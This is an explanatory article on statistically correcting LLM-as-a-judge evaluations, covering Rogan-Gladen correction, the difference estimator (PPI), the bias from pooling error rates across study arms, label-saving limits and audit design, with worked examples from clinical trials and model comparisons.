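In October 2026, Google published three-part guidance on auditing AI judges, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google advises teams to run the judge repeatedly on the same output to see whether its scores are stable. It also advises them to compare the judge with human experts, using a measure such as kappa that corrects for chance agreement, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most test cases are good. Finally, it recommends using several judges, either by giving each a single criterion or by running at least two different models on the same output and looking for disagreement.

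A separate Google page, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, suggests a target kappa of at least 0.61 for agreement between experts. Such a target can help find unclear instructions, but meeting it doesn't show that an estimated effect is correct. The support chatbot's judge had a kappa of 0.90 and still doubled the estimated success rate.

Google's advice covers the common faults of a judge in general use. Comparing different models can reveal that one of them has changed, but it can't reveal an error they share. According to Lagonsin, the guidance also omits checking the judge's accuracy separately for each version of the system being compared. That check matters most when teams use the scores to decide whether a change worked.

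In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug applications, the FDA asks companies to first state the question they want to answer and the model's "context of use", meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question. They then assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Finally, they plan tests suited to that risk, carry them out, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

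Under this framework, the same AI events committee could need very different evidence in two trials. If it only sorts cases for physicians who review every one, they may still catch its mistakes. If it alone decides the primary outcome of a trial meant to show that a drug is safe, missed events could put a harmful drug on the market. The company and the regulator choose the tests, so the framework does not by itself guarantee labels from every arm or a test with a known effect. But it gives the regulator a clear reason to ask for them, because a judge validated on one kind of drug has a different context of use when the next drug changes the evidence the judge reads.

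## Correcting the estimated effect with human labels

Human labels that reveal a judge's errors can also correct its estimate of the treatment effect. Experts label a small sample of the study's cases. Researchers then measure how the judge's verdicts differ from those labels and use the difference to adjust the judge's results for all the cases. The two standard methods date from the 1970s, and both can fail when researchers use the same adjustment for every arm.

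The depression trial shows how these corrections work. The judge reported recovery in 36% of treated patients and 25% of controls, when the true rates were 30% and 20%, so the estimated effect was 11 percentage points instead of 10. The judge's sensitivity was 0.85 in both arms, and its specificity was 0.85 in the treated arm and 0.90 in the control arm. Suppose the trial has 10,000 patients in each arm, and experts correctly label 200 randomly chosen patients in each.

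### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), they can work back from the rate it reports to the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges:

corrected rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

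The numerator subtracts the recoveries that the judge would report if nobody had recovered, and dividing by the denominator undoes the shrinkage. In the treated arm this gives (0.36 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.70, or 30%. In the control arm it gives 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. The corrected effect is 10 percentage points, which matches the true effect.

In practice researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the labelled sample, which adds uncertainty. If r is the judge's rate over n cases, p is the corrected rate, and the sample contains m₁ true successes and m₀ true failures, the variance is roughly

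[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Of the 200 labelled patients in the treated arm, about 60 have recovered and 140 have not. The formula gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 3.7 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the labels, so running the judge on more patients would barely reduce it. It is larger than the 3.2 points that researchers would get from ignoring the judge and using the recovery rate among the 200 labelled patients. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the standard error would be 1.8 points, so the correction would be worth making.

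The judge's errors on true successes and on true failures usually contribute unequally to the uncertainty in the corrected estimate. To get more out of each label, Lee and colleagues suggest that researchers first label about ten cases of each kind, see which kind contributes more, and then label more cases of that kind.

### The difference estimator

The second method does not need sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average over all cases and adds the average gap between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the labelled sample:

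corrected rate = judge's rate in all cases + average of (human label − judge's verdict) in the sample

Among the 200 labelled patients in the treated arm, the experts count about 60 recoveries and the judge about 72. The judge overcounts by 12 in 200, or 6 percentage points, so the correction lowers the estimated recovery rate from 36% to 30%. In the control arm, the experts count 40 recoveries and the judge 50, so the correction is 5 points and lowers the estimate from 25% to 20%.

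In machine learning, this method has been called prediction-powered inference since 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that its formula is identical to one survey statisticians have used since 1976. If the human-labeled sample is random, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the method adds back the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels, however large it is.

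The standard error in the treated arm is 2.7 points, against 3.2 for the labels alone. A tuned version, known as PPI++, does somewhat better by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all cases − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.64, which lowers the standard error to 2.4 points.

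Rogan-Gladen is less precise, but it can still work when the labelled sample has the wrong mix of cases. Suppose the 200 labels came from an earlier study in which half the patients recovered. The judge would mark 85 of the 100 recovered patients and 15 of the other 100 as recovered. That total of 100 matches the human labels, so the average gap between judge and human would be zero and the difference estimator would leave the rate at 36%. The sensitivity and specificity in that sample would still be 0.85, so Rogan-Gladen would still give 30%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. The advantage depends on the judge's verdict being affected only by whether the case is truly a success. This assumption fails when a judge responds to a drug's side effects or an answer's length.

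### One correction for both arms

It is tempting to pool the labels from both arms, since the pooled sample is twice as large.

| Method | Treated | Control | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Judge alone | 36% | 25% | 11 points |
| Difference estimator, separate gaps | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Difference estimator, one pooled gap | 30.5% | 19.5% | 11 points |
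| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, pooled error rates | 32.6% | 17.4% | 15 points |

The pooled gap is −5.5 points. Subtracting 5.5 from both rates brings each of them much closer to the truth and does nothing at all for the difference between them. Mozer derives the general result. If gap₁ and gap₀ are the true average gaps between label and verdict in the treated and control arms, then with pooling

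bias in the estimated effect = gap₀ − gap₁

or −5 − (−6) = 1 point here. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, so labelling more patients would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with error rates pooled across arms gives a worse estimate than no correction. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a pooled specificity of about 0.877, the method divides the judge's 11-point effect by 0.85 + 0.877 − 1, or 0.727, which raises it to about 15 points. This division assumes that the judge's error rates are equal in both arms and have therefore only shrunk the effect. Here the errors created part of the 11 points, and the correction enlarges that part too.

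The remedy is to estimate the correction separately in each arm. Survey statisticians routinely do this for subgroups, but Mozer finds that the literature on prediction-powered inference mostly omits this advice and presents the correction as a single number for the whole sample. Mozer gives the example of a writing course, a treatment that could change the judge's errors because the judge may score well-structured essays more accurately than untidy ones.

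Another shortcut is to replace the judge's verdict with the human label wherever one exists. This corrects only the labelled cases, so if 200 of the 10,000 patients in each arm have labels, it removes 2% of the bias.

### Labels shared between models

A company that tests a new model every week would like to label one set of answers, estimate its judge's error rates once and reuse those rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when two models share one set of labels. The models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, so the true difference in their accuracy was known. Two other models served as judges.

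In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned difference estimator, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With Mistral as the judge, the shared correction nearly tripled an estimate that already had the wrong sign. The corrected estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have concluded with some confidence that the better model was far worse. The sum Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 when Mistral judged Qwen's answers and only 0.09 when it judged Gemma's, and a correction that divides by such a small number magnifies any mismatch between the models.

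With separate labels, Rogan-Gladen no longer gave a falsely confident result, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. The tuned difference estimator got the direction right but overstated the lead by about ten points, and doubling its labels brought the estimate less than a point closer. The method is right on average when the labelled questions are chosen at random, so the overestimate may come from an unlucky split between the labelled questions and the rest. Whatever the cause, a judge this close to guessing provides very little information for a correction to use.

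Fiedler recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1 for each model, and the difference between the two values, before deciding whether to share labels. A large difference is a good reason not to share them, but a small one does not guarantee that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the difference in the judges' error rates was compatible with zero. With Mistral as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The tuned estimator with separate labels put the gap at 0.9 points and correctly found no clear difference.

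When a chatbot study compares answers in pairs, each comparison contains both arms, so there is only one win rate to correct and one gap to estimate. In the earlier example of a judge that favoured long answers, the new prompt won 62% of comparisons but should have won 50%. Human labels on a random sample of those comparisons would show an average gap of −12 points. Labels from last month's comparison, in which both prompts produced answers of the same length, would show no gap.

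### How many labels a judge can save

The corrected effect in the depression trial is right on average, but with 200 labels per arm its margin of error is about 7 points. The judge's uncorrected estimate of 11 points has a margin of error of only 1.3 points. In this trial, the uncorrected estimate would usually be closer to the truth because its bias is just one point. Researchers would need about 2,000 labels per arm before the corrected estimate was typically as close.

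They can't know that without the labels, though. If the drug did nothing, the same judge's scores would still show a benefit of 4 points with a margin of 1.2, a highly significant false effect, whereas the corrected estimate would be centred on zero.

A judge's contribution can be expressed as the number of labels it saves. In the treated arm, the plain difference estimator makes 200 labels worth about 280, and the tuned one makes them worth about 360. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such savings have a ceiling. For yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels by more than

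1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. They then show that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task (and at least half the time). A judge no more accurate than the model it judges can therefore at best halve the number of labels, even if it reads an unlimited number of answers.

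Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and its judge makes 10 mistakes. The most useful judge with that error rate rejects all 10 wrong answers and also 10 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, and researchers can't tell which without human labels. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is 0.44, so with the judge, researchers would need about 560 labels to match the precision of 1,000 labels alone. A judge that accepted every answer would also make 10 mistakes, but it wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed.

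The theorem has conditions, and each suggests a way round it:

- The judge must be no better at judging than the model is at the task. Checking can be much easier than doing, and a specialised judge may be very accurate. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.
- Experts must label a simple random sample. Dividing the cases into groups and sampling within each can help, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests on leading models it rarely gained more than another factor of two over ordinary sampling within groups.
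- The method must be unbiased without assuming anything about the judge, so it has to measure the judge's errors afresh for every model.

The judge in the depression trial does not meet the first condition, since it is right about 85% of treated patients and only 30% of them recover. It still saves slightly less than half the labels. Dorner and colleagues found similar results on real benchmarks. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judge saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged a far weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Having the judge give probabilities instead helped a little, but the saving was still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

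Later methods mostly address the third condition. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in the estimation, and one version lets those rates vary between kinds of output. If the rates were reliably known from another source, the method could in principle beat the ceiling, because the human labels would no longer be needed to estimate them. Sharing labels between models also relies on an assumption in place of additional labels, and Fiedler's biology result shows what can go wrong when that assumption is false.

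### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Many teams instead use the judge's verdicts for the cases where its confidence is high and have people decide the rest. In the EUCLID hybrid, human review of the least certain 30% of cases raised the share of events found. This approach usually improves the verdicts, but it can still make the estimated effect worse.

Suppose the depression judge is unsure about 3,000 of the 10,000 patients in each arm, and experts decide all of those correctly.

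| | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's errors before review | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Recoveries still missed after review | 100 | 200 |
| False recoveries left after review | 500 | 200 |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 94% | 96% |
| Reported recovery rate | 34% | 20% |

Human review raised accuracy from 85% to 94% in the treated arm and from 89% to 96% in the control arm, and the estimated effect moved from 11 points to 14. Review fully corrected the recovery rate in the control arm but not in the treated arm, where the judge gave high confidence scores to its verdicts that patients who slept better had recovered, so nobody reviewed those cases.

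Reviewers cannot find the remaining errors, because all of them are in cases the reviewers never saw. The judge's confidence doesn't reveal them either, since a confident mistake looks the same as a confident correct verdict. Leaving out the uncertain cases altogether is even riskier. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's abstentions can introduce further bias if they are related to how well the evaluated model performs.

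Experts can correct the estimate by labeling a random sample of the confident cases. If they label 200 of the 7,000 confident cases in the treated arm, their labels will average about 5.7 points lower than the model's. Those cases make up 70% of the arm, so the correction lowers the arm's estimated rate by 4 points, back to 30%, with a standard error of 1.4 points.

That is twice as precise as 200 random labels without the review, but the review took 3,000 more labels. If the experts had spread all 3,200 labels at random over the arm, the standard error would have been 0.6 points. Routing is worthwhile when each verdict matters, for example because a patient's doctor will act on it. For estimating an effect, it is enough to label uncertain cases somewhat more heavily. Mozer recommends an allocation rule from 1934, under which researchers label most heavily where the judge's errors vary most.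 Here, the uncertain 30% of patients would get about 45% of the labels.

### When the labelled cases choose themselves

Researchers cannot always draw a random sample. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (Isenberg, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed ASPIRE, a trial at 30 children's clinics in the US. The clinics were meant to counsel parents on storing guns safely and offer them free cable locks. All the clinics had a reminder in the electronic record, and half also had training and support for staff. At each of roughly 47,300 visits, clinicians recorded whether they had delivered the programme. The researchers wanted to know whether parents had received it, but only 4,621 parents answered the survey.

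In this study, clinicians' records took the place of an AI judge's labels, and parents' answers were the reference standard. The published counts show that the error in the records depended strongly on the study arm. When parents said they had received the programme, clinicians had recorded it 84% of the time in the clinics with extra support and 58% of the time in the others. Specificity was about the same in both arms, at 78% and 79%.

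The parents who replied were not a random sample, and receiving the programme may have made them more willing to reply. That would distort the average gap, as the sample from an earlier study did in the depression trial. Isenberg and colleagues therefore used a method related to Rogan-Gladen that lets error rates vary with the arm and with characteristics of the patient and clinic. The method assumes that, among similar visits in the same arm with the same true outcome, whether a parent replied was unrelated to what the clinician wrote down. This is plausible because parents don't see the clinician's entry.

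| Method | Effect of extra support, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' records alone | 13.1 | 1.7 to 30.3 |
| Records corrected with parents' replies | 11.1 | −1.3 to 23.5 |
| Parents' replies alone, reweighted for who answered | 9.5 | −1.6 to 21.6 |

Only the uncorrected estimate is statistically significant. The three estimates are close and their intervals overlap almost entirely, so the trial does not show which method is right. Simulations are more informative because the true effect is known. In them, reweighting the replies gave a biased result when the outcome affected who replied, and so did a correction that used the same error rates in both arms. The proposed method came close to the true effect if it included the characteristics that influenced the errors. Without them, it could estimate a true effect of about 18 points as 12.

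A company faces the same difficulty when it checks its support chatbot's judge against a customer survey. This kind of correction can still work if customers whose problem was solved are more or less likely to answer than other customers. But the requirement is not met if customers are more likely to answer after a chat that ended with a confident announcement and the judge also scores such chats higher.

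### An audit that reads only what the judge flags

Even a careful audit can check the wrong thing. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a small language model to label which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work, and estimated how much more those jobs paid. The AI's label here defines the groups being compared, rather than the outcome as in the studies discussed so far, but the lesson about audits still applies.

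The usual check is to read some of the postings that the model flagged as remote and count how many really are. This model would have passed easily, because it flagged only about 1% of the postings that employers had entered as not remote, and 86% of those turned out on reading to be remote jobs that the employer had entered wrongly. But it missed 55% of all remote jobs, which this check does not measure. Correction raised the estimated pay gap from 0.086 on a logarithmic scale (about 9%) to 0.14 (about 15%), so the original estimate was nearly 40% too low.

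The number of missed jobs explains only part of the bias. The model caught remote jobs when remote work was mentioned at the top of a short posting and missed them when it was mentioned once in a long one. Long postings tend to be for better-paid work, and the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than otherwise similar ones the model caught. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared. More data would not have helped. In 200 resampled datasets of the original size, the uncorrected 95% interval never contained the corrected value.

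Finding misses takes a lot of reading because they are scattered among the many cases the judge did not flag. In the group of postings where remote work was rarest, there were 44 remote jobs among 3,536 unflagged postings, so reading 100 of them would turn up about one. Farahat's audit therefore sampled flagged and unflagged postings separately, within groups defined by how likely the model was to flag them, and sampled more where misses were more likely. It then weighted each sampled posting by the number of postings it represented, which was as high as about 300.

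The readers did not see the salary. When a person could see it, their decisions about remote work varied with pay about three times as steeply as when they could not, though the data were too few to be conclusive. Claude read the audit records first, and Farahat made or reconciled every final decision, so the reference standard was not entirely free of AI influence.

An outcome judge for rare events needs the same kind of audit. Suppose a judge accepts 200 heart attacks among 10,000 patients in one arm. Experts read all 200 records and confirm 190. They also read a sample of 500 records from the other 9,800 patients and find 5 heart attacks, which implies about 98 among all 9,800. The corrected total is about 288, so the judge missed about a third of the real heart attacks, even though 95% of those it accepted were correct. Because the experts found only 5 misses, the margin of error is about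 85 heart attacks either way, and almost all of it comes from the records that the judge rejected.

### A procedure for a study with two arms

1. **Fix the judge.** Do this before comparing the arms, and run the same version on every case, labelled or not. Mozer warns that providers often update their models without notice, and a gap measured on one version may not apply to the next.
2. **Sample at random within each arm.** Include cases that the judge accepted, rejected and was confident about. If some kinds of case are more likely to be chosen, record the probabilities and weight the labels accordingly. A small pilot shows how many labels the study needs. For a margin of 3 points on the effect in the depression trial, it would take about 1,200 per arm with the plain difference estimator and 1,600 without the judge.
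3. **Label blind.** The experts should see neither the judge's verdict nor, as far as possible, the arm.
4. **Correct each arm separately.** The difference estimator, preferably tuned, is the better default with a random sample. Rogan-Gladen is useful when the labelled sample has a different share of successes from the study and the judge's error rates can be trusted to carry over. If both arms answer the same questions, the calculation of uncertainty should keep each pair of answers together.
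5. **Report both estimates.** Give the judge's own effect and the corrected one, each with its confidence interval, along with the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each arm. If the judge alone finds 11 points with a margin of 1.3 and the corrected figure is 10 with a margin of 7, readers should know that the narrow margin leaves out the judge's errors.
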